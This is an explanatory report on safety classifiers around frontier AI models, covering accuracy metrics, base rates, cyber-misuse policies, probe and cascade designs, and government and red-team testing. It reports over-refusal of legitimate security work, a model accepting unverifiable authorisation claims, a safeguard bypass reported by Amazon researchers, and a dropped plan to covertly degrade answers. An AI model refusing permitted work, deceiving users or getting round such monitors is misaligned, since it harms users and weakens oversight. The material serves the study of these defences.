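# Safety classifiers on frontier AI models: accuracy claims, false positives in coding, and government testing

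## What is a safety classifier, and why put one around a model?

A safety classifier is an automated system that runs alongside an AI model and checks whether someone is using the model for something dangerous. It reads the text going into or coming out of the model, or the model's internal state, then either lets the exchange continue or blocks it. Companies that build the strongest language models use classifiers mainly against requests for help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

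Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called its classifiers "separate AI systems" in its launch post for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. A classifier is usually much smaller than the model it guards, and it never writes the answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks extend beyond the user's question to everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so a harmless question about an attached document can trigger a block because of what the document contains.

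Governments test these systems too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has tested two versions of Fable 5's safeguards. Staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tried to break the safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, includes their interim findings.

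### Why not simply train the model to refuse?

Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests, after it has learned from a large body of text. That behavior is then stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, along with everything else the model has learned.

On ordinary misuse this works fairly well. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, with no classifiers running. The prompts covered 16 areas of the company's usage policy in seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 97.09% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.03% of the legitimate prompts on sensitive subjects. Reviewers also found that it considered where a conversation was heading. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, each phrased as a technical question. The model declined the later requests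 because of what it had already been asked for.

Still, about 3 in 100 harmful prompts got a response that helped, which is a lot when the request is for ransomware. These were single prompts, so the figure does not measure how often an attacker with days to spare would succeed.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests also has trouble telling customers apart. A security tester with a client's written permission and a thief can type the same sentence, and a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the other. A developer can switch off a separate classifier for the tester and leave it on for everyone else. Adding a classifier also means an attacker has to fool two systems. The developer can replace the classifier without changing the main model. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic responded with a new classifier and had the model back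 on sale by 1 July.

The drawback of adding a classifier is a second source of wrongful blocks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a switch to a weaker model, though the question soon stopped doing so. This was a false positive, meaning that the classifier blocked a request the developer's policy allows. When the main model itself declines a benign request, it is usually called over-refusal.

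Users can easily confuse the two because both feel like a refusal, and the published figures don't clear up the confusion. With its classifiers running, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the benign prompts in Anthropic's test. The launch post said the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Both figures can be right because the test prompts cover violence, child safety, elections and many other subjects, and presumably few of them come near the subjects the new classifiers cover. So the 0.01% figure doesn't show how often a classifier will interrupt a programmer's work.

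### One model, sold two ways

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day. Both use the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported. Fable 5 went to the general public, while Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of critical software.

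When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The same happened when they suspected distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In the Claude apps, this fallback happens automatically and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect to the model directly get a block with a stated reason, unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

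When a request trips the classifier, a Fable 5 user loses access to a much stronger ability to write exploits, meaning code that turns a flaw into control over a program. One of Anthropic's tests gave each model a set of known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked for a working exploit. Mythos 5 produced one in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The test left out some of the browser's outer protections, so neither figure is a success rate against a real user's machine, but the gap between the models is very large.

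The two models are closer on other tasks. In the CyberGym benchmark, a model gets a rough description of a known vulnerability and has to reproduce it. Mythos 5 succeeded on 83.8% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 on 78.1%. The classifier therefore mostly blocks access to the skill of building attacks, since Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at reproducing known vulnerabilities from a description.

Anthropic can also turn safeguards on or off separately for each subject. At launch it announced a programme that would give selected biology researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards still in place. One set of weights can therefore serve the public, network defenders and biologists, with classifiers determining which abilities each group can use. This is much simpler than training a separate model for each group.

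The arrangement continued with the November pair, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also presents as one model. Organisations can apply for access to the Mythos version. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also attributes the whole difference to looser safeguards on Mythos, chiefly in biology and cybersecurity.

The obvious weakness of a classifier is that the model behind it still has the dangerous ability. Someone who gets fully past Fable 5's safeguards gets Mythos 5, which can help them more than a weak model could. Understanding AI gives this as the reason the filters are so strict. The same risk helps explain why the bypass that Amazon reported, though minor by Anthropic's account, led to the withdrawal of both models in June.

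Developers decide separately what happens after a classifier fires, and Anthropic got one such decision wrong at first. Besides the subjects above, Fable 5's classifiers watch for attempts to build rival frontier models. Anthropic originally planned to lower the quality of its answers to those requests without telling the user. Researchers objected that nobody could then trust the model's benchmark results or any of its other output. Within two days Anthropic had changed the plan, and these requests now fall back openly.

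### Layers

Anthropic uses classifiers as one of several imperfect barriers, so that a request that gets past one meets another, an approach it calls defence in depth. Access controls determine who may use which version of a model, and refusal training shapes the model's own response. Classifiers act during the exchange, with a check that takes little compute on all traffic and a closer look at whatever that check flags. Afterwards, the company monitors for misuse spread over many requests, and for this purpose it keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. The barriers probably don't fail independently, because a disguise good enough to get past the main model has a fair chance of getting past the classifier too. Two barriers that each miss one attempt in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their failures were independent, but with this overlap the real figure would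 be somewhere between one in a hundred and one in ten.

### How to score a classifier

Every request that a classifier checks ends in one of four ways:

- The request is harmful and the classifier blocks it.
- The request is harmful and the classifier misses it.
- The request is benign and the classifier blocks it (a false positive).
- The request is benign and the classifier allows it.

The developer's own policy determines what counts as "harmful" or "benign." In a follow-up post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development among the things the classifiers should block, even though security professionals do it every day with permission. Blocking a professional's exploit development therefore counts as correct, whatever the person intended. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so blocking it counts as a false positive.

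Three measures follow from the four outcomes:

- Recall = harmful blocked ÷ (harmful blocked + harmful missed)
- False-positive rate = benign blocked ÷ (benign blocked + benign allowed)
- Precision = harmful blocked ÷ (harmful blocked + benign blocked)

Recall is measured only on harmful requests and the false-positive rate only on benign ones, so neither changes merely because attacks become more or less common. Precision does change, because it is calculated from both groups.

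ExploitBench, a benchmark whose tasks are to write exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine, provides a real example of recall. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, a recall of 99.3%. Each attempt was a long series of steps, and the flag came after 27 of them on average, so a count by step would look quite different from a count by attempt. Every attempt was an attack, with no ordinary programming for the classifier to block by mistake, so the result doesn't measure false positives or precision.

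Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks the request. Suppose a question about safe password storage scores 0.2, a request to look for weaknesses in a piece of code scores 0.6, and a request for ransomware scores 0.97. A threshold of 0.8 blocks only the ransomware request, while a threshold of 0.5 also blocks the code review. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more benign ones. To reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, the developer needs a better classifier.

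Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

### The base-rate problem

In a hypothetical example, a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which most people would call excellent.

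| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Benign sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches 99 of the 100 malicious sessions but also flags 9,999 benign ones. Of its 10,098 flags, 99 are correct, so its precision is about 1%.

Nothing has gone wrong with the classifier. Benign sessions outnumber malicious ones by 9,999 to 1, and one per cent of a huge group is far bigger than 99 per cent of a tiny one. The share of malicious sessions in the total, here 0.01%, is the base rate, and it enters the calculation directly (this is Bayes' theorem, applied to flags):

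Precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If 1% of sessions were malicious, half of the same classifier's flags would be correct. At the original base rate, perfect recall would catch only one more attacker and leave precision at about 1%. Reducing the false-positive rate helps far more. A rate of 0.1% would raise precision to about 9%, and a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 would make half the flags correct.

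Calling this classifier "99% accurate" could mean that it catches 99% of attacks, that it leaves 99% of benign sessions alone, or that 99% of all its decisions are right. All three are true in this example, yet about 99 in 100 flags are mistakes. A classifier that never blocked anything would do better on the third measure, with 99.99% of its decisions right. To judge an accuracy claim, a reader needs both error rates and the base rate. The base rate is the hardest to get, because the malicious sessions that a classifier misses look much like benign ones in the company's records.

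The same caution applies to Anthropic's statement that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. That figure counts every intervention, whether correct or mistaken. Some were intended, because at launch the company chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The share of sessions with a wrongful block is therefore also below 5%, and could be well below it.

A classifier with low precision can also be acceptable, depending on what happens to the people it flags. If a flag closed the customer's account, it would be absurd to shut out 9,999 innocent customers to stop 99 attackers. If a flag means getting an answer from a somewhat weaker model, many people would accept that many false positives, though probably fewer of those who had paid for the stronger model to help with difficult code.

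## What is a cyber classifier supposed to block?

A programmer pastes a login function into Fable 5 and asks whether anyone could get past it without a password. The classifier blocks the request. The block is correct and raises recall if the policy treats every search for security holes as harmful, but it is a false positive if the policy treats the search as ordinary code review. Two companies with the same classifier and the same customers could therefore publish very different recall and false positive rates.

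Anthropic published its policy in July 2026, shortly after Fable 5 went back on sale. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories and calls two of them "dual use" because the work helps both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging ransomware; hiding a program from antivirus software; moving stolen data out of a network | Block all of it |
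| High-risk dual use | Writing an exploit; penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission); escaping from a virtual machine | Block all of it until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models already find; scanning public servers; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
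| Benign use | Debugging; secure coding; fixing a known vulnerability; translating code into a safer language | Allow all of it |

Fraud, cheating in games, web scraping and cryptocurrency theft are not on the list, even when they involve code. Separate classifiers handle some of these, and Anthropic considers others harmless. Allowing a request for a scraping tool therefore doesn't count as a miss for a cyber classifier.

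### What attackers gain and what defenders gain

Anthropic considers every security skill dual use to some degree, so it sorts requests by how much the help would benefit attackers and defenders. Criminals can make money from ransomware, but defenders have almost no use for it, so it clearly belongs in the prohibited category.

Other entries in that category are harder to defend on this ground. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, including evading detection and moving data out of a network. A company that wants to know whether its monitoring would detect a data theft has to stage one. Anthropic still prohibits help with these techniques because they appear so often in real attacks and can do so much harm. That is a reasonable argument about the harm of helping attackers, but it doesn't show that defenders don't need the help.

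The purpose of the code matters more than the type of programming. Ordinary debugging is benign, but debugging a computer worm is prohibited. Taking malware apart to learn how it works is also benign, since that is how defenders learn to detect it.

In high-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits or stealing credentials, professionals and attackers differ only in whether they have permission. A classifier can read a claim of permission in the conversation but can't check it. Leaving the decision to the main model wouldn't solve this. Anthropic reports in the system card for Fable 5.1, the version released on 1 September 2026, that the underlying model accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model from July.

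Security professionals object that this line stops them from doing their jobs. By August, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said that fewer unnecessary refusals help authorised researchers "preserve momentum". He was speaking as a customer in a product announcement, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), so his praise for the product should carry less weight, but the complaint behind it is harder to dismiss because the developers agree with it. Anthropic describes high-risk dual use as part of security professionals' day-to-day work and presents the block as temporary.

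According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules, and professionals can apply to the company's Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards. In September, though, the programme did not yet cover Mythos 5.1, the strongest public model, so a penetration tester who wanted fewer blocks had to use the weaker Opus 5.

A false-positive rate doesn't measure any of this frustration, because these blocks are correct under the policy. Blocking debugging or secure coding is a mistake by the developer's own standard, whatever one's view of dual use. Anthropic intends to block a large share of requests to scan public servers, so blocking one is usually not a mistake by that standard.

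### The safety margin

Anthropic accepts both kinds of block to keep a safety margin, which means letting a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. A wider margin makes sense when a missed harmful request could do more damage. Anthropic describes the model behind Fable 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It knew that a wide margin would annoy people, but accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities to the general public. It made a similar choice for Fable 5.1, which has a wider margin than Opus 5. With all safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 98.0% of trials on the Firefox test described earlier, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5.

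The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks only slightly shift the boundary between blocked and allowed requests. If the classifier was already blocking a band of harmless requests, a small shift lets through only some of those.

Anthropic puts the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in June into this minor class. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same problems to other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find the vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

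Anthropic was evaluating its own work, although it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the US government. The list of vulnerabilities fits the low-risk category in the policy that Anthropic published a few weeks later. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because the policy classes exploit development as high-risk and makes no exception for exploits that other models can already develop.

A wide safety margin also makes error rates harder to interpret. Anthropic says that the margin overlaps considerably with low-risk dual use, and it describes blocks on benign work as "false positives as part of the safety margin". Such a block is an error under the policy, but also a foreseen result of where Anthropic set the threshold. Blocks on low-risk dual-use requests are even harder to classify, because the policy neither clearly allows nor clearly forbids those requests.

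A hypothetical test set of 1,000 benign requests, 100 low-risk ones and 50 prohibited or high-risk ones shows how much this matters. The classifier blocks 10 of the benign requests, 60 of the low-risk ones and 49 of the prohibited or high-risk ones.

| How the low-risk requests count | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the test | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1.0% | 49 ÷ 50 = 98.0% |
| As requests to allow | 70 ÷ 1,100 = 6.4% | 49 ÷ 50 = 98.0% |
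| As requests to block | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1.0% | 109 ÷ 150 = 72.7% |

The classifier made the same 1,150 decisions in every row. Someone who wanted to advertise it would choose the first row.

Anthropic's published tests come closest to that first row. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic measured recall on prohibited and high-risk requests, and wrongful blocks on real traffic that a language model had graded as purely defensive. A third test covered searching for vulnerabilities. These are sensible tests, but none covers scanning public servers or most other low-risk work, so the results show little about how wide the margin is where Anthropic most expects to find it.

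### Vulnerability finding

The request "find the security flaws in this code" is especially hard to classify because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. Benny Czarny, chief executive of the security company OPSWAT, made this point about Fable 5 in IT Brief Australia, saying that researchers could use such a discovery to patch systems faster, while attackers could exploit it.

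The argument for letting models search for flaws is that finding and responsibly disclosing them does more good than harm, because defenders learn what to fix. Security researchers have argued this for years, and Anthropic cites the US government's agreement that it holds "in the vast majority of cases". But attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report, or by working backwards from the patch that fixes a flaw. Anthropic initially blocked the automatic writing of exploits but allowed much of the searching.

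The July policy still put "high-uplift" vulnerability finding in the high-risk category, where uplift means ability that attackers would not otherwise have. The test is whether other widely available models could easily find the same flaw. If they could, blocking the request would mostly hurt defenders, since an attacker would use another model. If only Fable 5 could find it, the answer would give an attacker information they couldn't get from another model.

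Anthropic illustrates the same reasoning in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model tricked into finding the flaw at that time would have given attackers something that, Anthropic assumes, no other tool could supply. The same answer from a model today would add nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw.

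This principle is reasonable, but a classifier would struggle to apply it because a request to check a file for flaws reads the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw only a top expert would notice. Nobody knows which it contains until the model has checked. The right classification also changes over time. When a competitor releases a better model, some high-uplift flaws become low-risk, so some labels in a test set from July would then be wrong.

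Defenders have another reason to dislike the test, because it withholds the model's help on exactly the flaws they can't find by other means. Anthropic partly addresses this with Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests patches for people to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, so they get the stronger model's findings without direct access to it.

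### Source code but not binaries

Within weeks Anthropic moved to a simpler rule. Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, kept Fable 5's safeguards, except that Anthropic now allowed every user to search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 followed in September. Both models still block such searches in compiled binaries.

Source code is the text that programmers write. A compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer runs, and usually removes most of what makes the code readable, such as comments and meaningful names. Companies usually have the source code of software they write but only the binaries of software they buy. Anthropic reasons that someone looking for flaws in a binary is more often an attacker without access to the source, while someone who has the source is more often its maintainer.

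A classifier can apply this rule much more easily than the July test, because source code looks different from machine instructions and the rule doesn't require guessing how difficult an undiscovered flaw will be.

The capability results for Fable 5.1 also give the change some support. In a test on open-source projects, Anthropic asked its models, without safeguards, to find a flaw and build an attack on it. The model behind Fable 5.1 found something in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5 and 80.0% for Mythos 5. The models differed far more in building attacks. The model behind Fable 5.1 took full control of the program on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on 4. If the strongest model has little advantage at finding flaws, letting the public use it to find them gives attackers little they didn't already have. However, a crash was enough to score in this test, so the result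 is weaker evidence about the very complex flaws that worried Anthropic in July.

The rule can still let attackers through and block defenders. Much important software is open source, so an attacker can download the code as easily as its maintainer can. A hospital that wants to check the software in a medical device may have only the binary. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes have innocent reasons for searching binaries, but blocks those searches anyway. Malware analysis must be especially hard to classify, since it is on the benign list but usually begins with a binary.

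On balance the new rule looks like an improvement, mainly because programmers can predict what it will do. Anthropic also expected it to block fewer legitimate requests.

It also changed what counts as a failure of the safeguards. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, reported 11 possible breaks. In one, the model found a vulnerability and patched it, and Anthropic replied that its policy permits this. In tests by another firm, Gray Swan, the model identified flaws in code files and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, which the policy also permits unless the result is a working exploit. If Amazon's researchers were working from source code in June, most of what they got from Fable 5 through a bypass was available to any user by September.

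### Where OpenAI draws its lines

OpenAI's definition of misuse gives more weight to permission. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page for customers, counts dual-use work as "cyber abuse" if someone does it with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation they have. Under this definition, one request can be abuse and an identical one legitimate. Since software can't detect intent, OpenAI relies heavily on sorting its customers.

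The general public gets the narrowest access. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, will review code for security and patch it but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real by using it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's monitoring system also restricts people outside its access programme from using AI agents for large-scale vulnerability research and from developing exploits that chain several flaws together.

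Anthropic's four categories have no equivalent of OpenAI's restriction on scale. Checking one program for flaws and sending agents through a thousand programs count as the same task there, provided the source code is available. OpenAI explained in the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, that it wanted to make malicious use at scale harder while leaving people free to do the daily work of securing systems. The distinction seems sensible because a maintainer normally has a limited amount of code to look after, though large security firms are an exception.

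OpenAI also changes what it blocks according to the customer's record. For accounts it considers higher-risk, it switches Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most of the dual-use work Astra would normally allow. The same request can therefore be acceptable from one customer but not from another, which makes a single false-positive rate for the whole service even harder to interpret.

Approved defenders can apply for Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives them the general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work. In published results, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks of the kind security teams run against their own organisations, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

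Daybreak Blue removes all system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model that preceded Astra, yet OpenAI found that completion of requests for more advanced attack work rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%. The model still refused nearly all of them because of its training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist version in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. At OpenAI, then, the classifiers mostly determine who can get a proof-of-concept exploit, and the model's training determines who can get anything more dangerous.

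Even approved customers may not use the models for data theft, malware, or destructive or unauthorised testing, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the post announcing the programme of the same name. Yet one example OpenAI published in August shows GPT-5.6-Cyber agreeing to write a tool that decrypts the cookies stored by a browser on a Mac. Anthropic's prohibited category includes "stealers", programs that collect this kind of data. OpenAI can treat the tool as legitimate because an approved tester asked for it, whereas Anthropic's prohibition applies regardless of who asks.

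The two companies also respond differently to a flag. A Fable user whose request is flagged usually gets an answer from an older model. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a developer whose traffic looks suspicious often enough can temporarily lose access to the model, and so can the developer's whole organisation if it hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier. OpenAI warns on the same page that legitimate security work may occasionally set off the checks. It had already given this warning before Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

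OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* recommends that people whose requests run into these checks ask for a defensive outcome and leave out exploit detail the task doesn't need. It adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. That is true of the policy, but the advice can only help if wording affects the classifier.

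## How is such a classifier built and run?

Developers train a classifier on a very large number of example conversations, each labeled "harmful" or "harmless", rather than programming the policy into it as a list of rules. They adjust the classifier until its scores agree with the labels. It then scores new conversations by what they have in common with the examples, so wording affects the score. If the examples contain too little ordinary security work, the classifier will probably block such work.

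### From a written policy to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed public account of how to build a safety classifier, though it omits some information for security reasons. Its classifiers, developed at Anthropic, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than hacking. Anthropic later based Fable 5's cyber classifiers on the same approach.

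Sharma and colleagues began with a plain-language policy, which they called a constitution, listing what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed topics included high-school chemistry. They considered the list of allowed topics essential for limiting wrongful blocks, presumably because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry would learn to treat all chemistry as dangerous.

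The team then had a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to help but not to refuse, write example questions in every category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. Another language model filtered out cases where the helpful-only model had refused anyway. If the policy changes, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new examples, which is much quicker than collecting them.

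The team then augmented the examples, which means making altered copies that keep the original meaning. It translated and paraphrased them, varied the standing instructions that came before them, and rewrote them as known kinds of jailbreak. It also used a language model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. To keep false positives down, the team added a large pool of harmless conversations from contractors, not customers.

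The team used all this to fine-tune two language models, which means training finished models further on a single task. One became an input classifier, which reads the prompt, and the other became an output classifier, which reads the answer as the main model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer there. Users can therefore watch an answer appear as usual, without waiting for a check at the end.

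Developers typically set the threshold using harmless traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's next generation of the system, set it so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The developer decides how many harmless conversations it is willing to block and accepts whatever recall the classifier reaches at that level. The choice of harmless traffic matters a great deal because WildChat covers whatever people bring to a chatbot, so a classifier that blocks 0.1% of it could block a far larger share of the conversations of someone who writes network software.

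Testers then attack the finished system, and the developer retrains it on the attacks that got through. Anthropic did this after the June bypass, when it worked with the US government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

### What the first generation achieved

Sharma and colleagues built an early prototype that was hard to break but refused far too much. They then trained an improved version for chemical weapons and tested it on automated jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. The main model alone refused 14% of the attempts, while the system with classifiers refused over 95%.

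The improved version raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A company might accept that for a few dangerous subjects, but the extra computing would grow quickly if it added more classifiers.

The early prototype also showed that even a good classifier depends on the software around it. A fault in that software let the system send up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it, so one tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak.

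### Judging the question and the answer together

In the 2025 design, the input classifier saw only the question and the output classifier saw only the answer. An answer such as "Yes, run it on all of them tonight and delete the copies afterwards" could be part of routine maintenance or of an attack, and only the question shows which. The input classifier couldn't tell from the question alone whether the main model would refuse, give a harmless overview or supply the dangerous details.

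Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier". It reads the prompt first, then checks the answer in small batches as the main model writes it, taking the prompt into account each time. Human testers found 2 serious weaknesses in about 226,000 attempts on this system, compared with 13 in about 695,000 on the older design. The rate fell by more than half, but two weaknesses are too few to make the exact ratio reliable. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run, because a larger model now read every answer.

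Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggest that the benefit of checking both prompts and answers depends on the subject. On a deliberately difficult set of biology conversations, OpenAI's monitoring had a recall of 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on answers and 94.8% overall. In cybersecurity the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If "overall" includes conversations caught at either point, checking prompts as well as answers added about five percentage points in biology and less than one in cybersecurity. OpenAI combines the results of separate checks, so these figures don't measure what a single classifier gains by reading the prompt and answer together.

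### Reading the model's activations

A language model turns each token into thousands of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. They carry a good deal of information about what the text means, and the model computes them anyway. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses them as input, so it doesn't need a second language model to process the text.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

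- z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b
- score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations at the current token. Training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 6 gives 0.998, and a z of −4 gives 0.018.

Running a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

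A single token can easily set off a probe by accident. A programmer's request to "kill" a process might contain one token with a z of 6 and fifteen with a z of −4. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by averaging z over 16 tokens during training, which in this example gives −3.4 and a score of about 0.03. In live use they keep a moving average, which has a similar effect and needs less memory.

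The team also had to decide how much each token should count in training, because each example has one label for the whole exchange but the probe scores every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. If every token counted equally, training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5, because it would be labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. The team instead weighted each token by e^z, using the averaged z, and divided by the total for the exchange. Tokens with low scores then count for almost nothing, so the probe learns mainly from the harmful passage in a harmful exchange. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily against the probe, which is sensible because a single alarm can cut off an answer.

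On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the resulting probe was almost as hard to get past as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let a probe block anything on its own.

A probe can delay a model's output even if it does little arithmetic. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this delay at Reflection AI, using the company's model Beam. They ran Beam on four graphics chips for 64 simultaneous users and held back every token until a probe had scored it. When the probe shared a chip with the model, output slowed by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth chip for the probe cut the slowdown to 0.6%.

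### Two stages and what they cost

In a cascade, a fast, cheap check runs on everything, and a slower, more accurate check runs only on what the first one flags. This can save money even if the first check raises too many false alarms to be used alone.

Expected cost per request = cost of the first check + (share escalated × cost of the second check)

Suppose a language-model classifier costs $1 per 1,000 requests and a service handles a million requests. The price is invented, but the proportions below come from Cunningham and colleagues, who tried a cascade that used a smaller language model as the first check and later one that used a probe instead.

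| Design | First check | Second check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model classifier reads everything | none | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Model a third of the size reads everything and escalates 10% | $333 | $100 | $433 |
| Probe reads everything and escalates 5.5% | under $1 | $55 | about $55 |

In the middle row, the first check accounts for 77% of the compute, so making the second check more efficient would save little. The probe almost eliminates the first check's compute. The total falls by a factor of about eight, the same reduction Cunningham and colleagues reported for their real system.

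The same structure limits accuracy:

- Recall of the cascade = share of harmful requests escalated × share of those that the second check blocks
- False-positive rate of the cascade = share of benign requests escalated × share of those that the second check blocks

If the first check escalates 98% of harmful requests and the second blocks 99% of what it receives, the cascade blocks 97% of harmful requests. Even a perfect second check could only raise this to 98%, because it never sees the requests that the first check lets through. False positive rates also multiply, which makes the combined rate much lower. If the first check escalates 5% of benign requests and the second blocks 1% of those, the cascade blocks 0.05% of benign requests. A developer can therefore set the first threshold low, and Cunningham and colleagues set theirs low enough to catch the vast majority of examples from their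 own attack tests.

If the probe misses something harmful in a long conversation, it may still escalate the conversation before the harmful part is complete, because it scores every later token as well.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow deployment", where it scored conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99 of every 100 of those exchanges, so the full system flagged 0.05% of the traffic. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing of the single exchange classifier.

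The drop from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% is weaker evidence of improvement than the paper suggests, because the older figure was an increase in refusals, measured on different traffic and with different classifiers. When the researchers rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of traffic. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the cascade without a probe 0.036%, both less than the final system. Adding the probe greatly reduced the compute the safeguards needed, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt, but it didn't reduce refusals.

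### The design around Fable 5

Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the same two stages. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and sends what it flags to a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. The system then combines the two results to decide whether to block.

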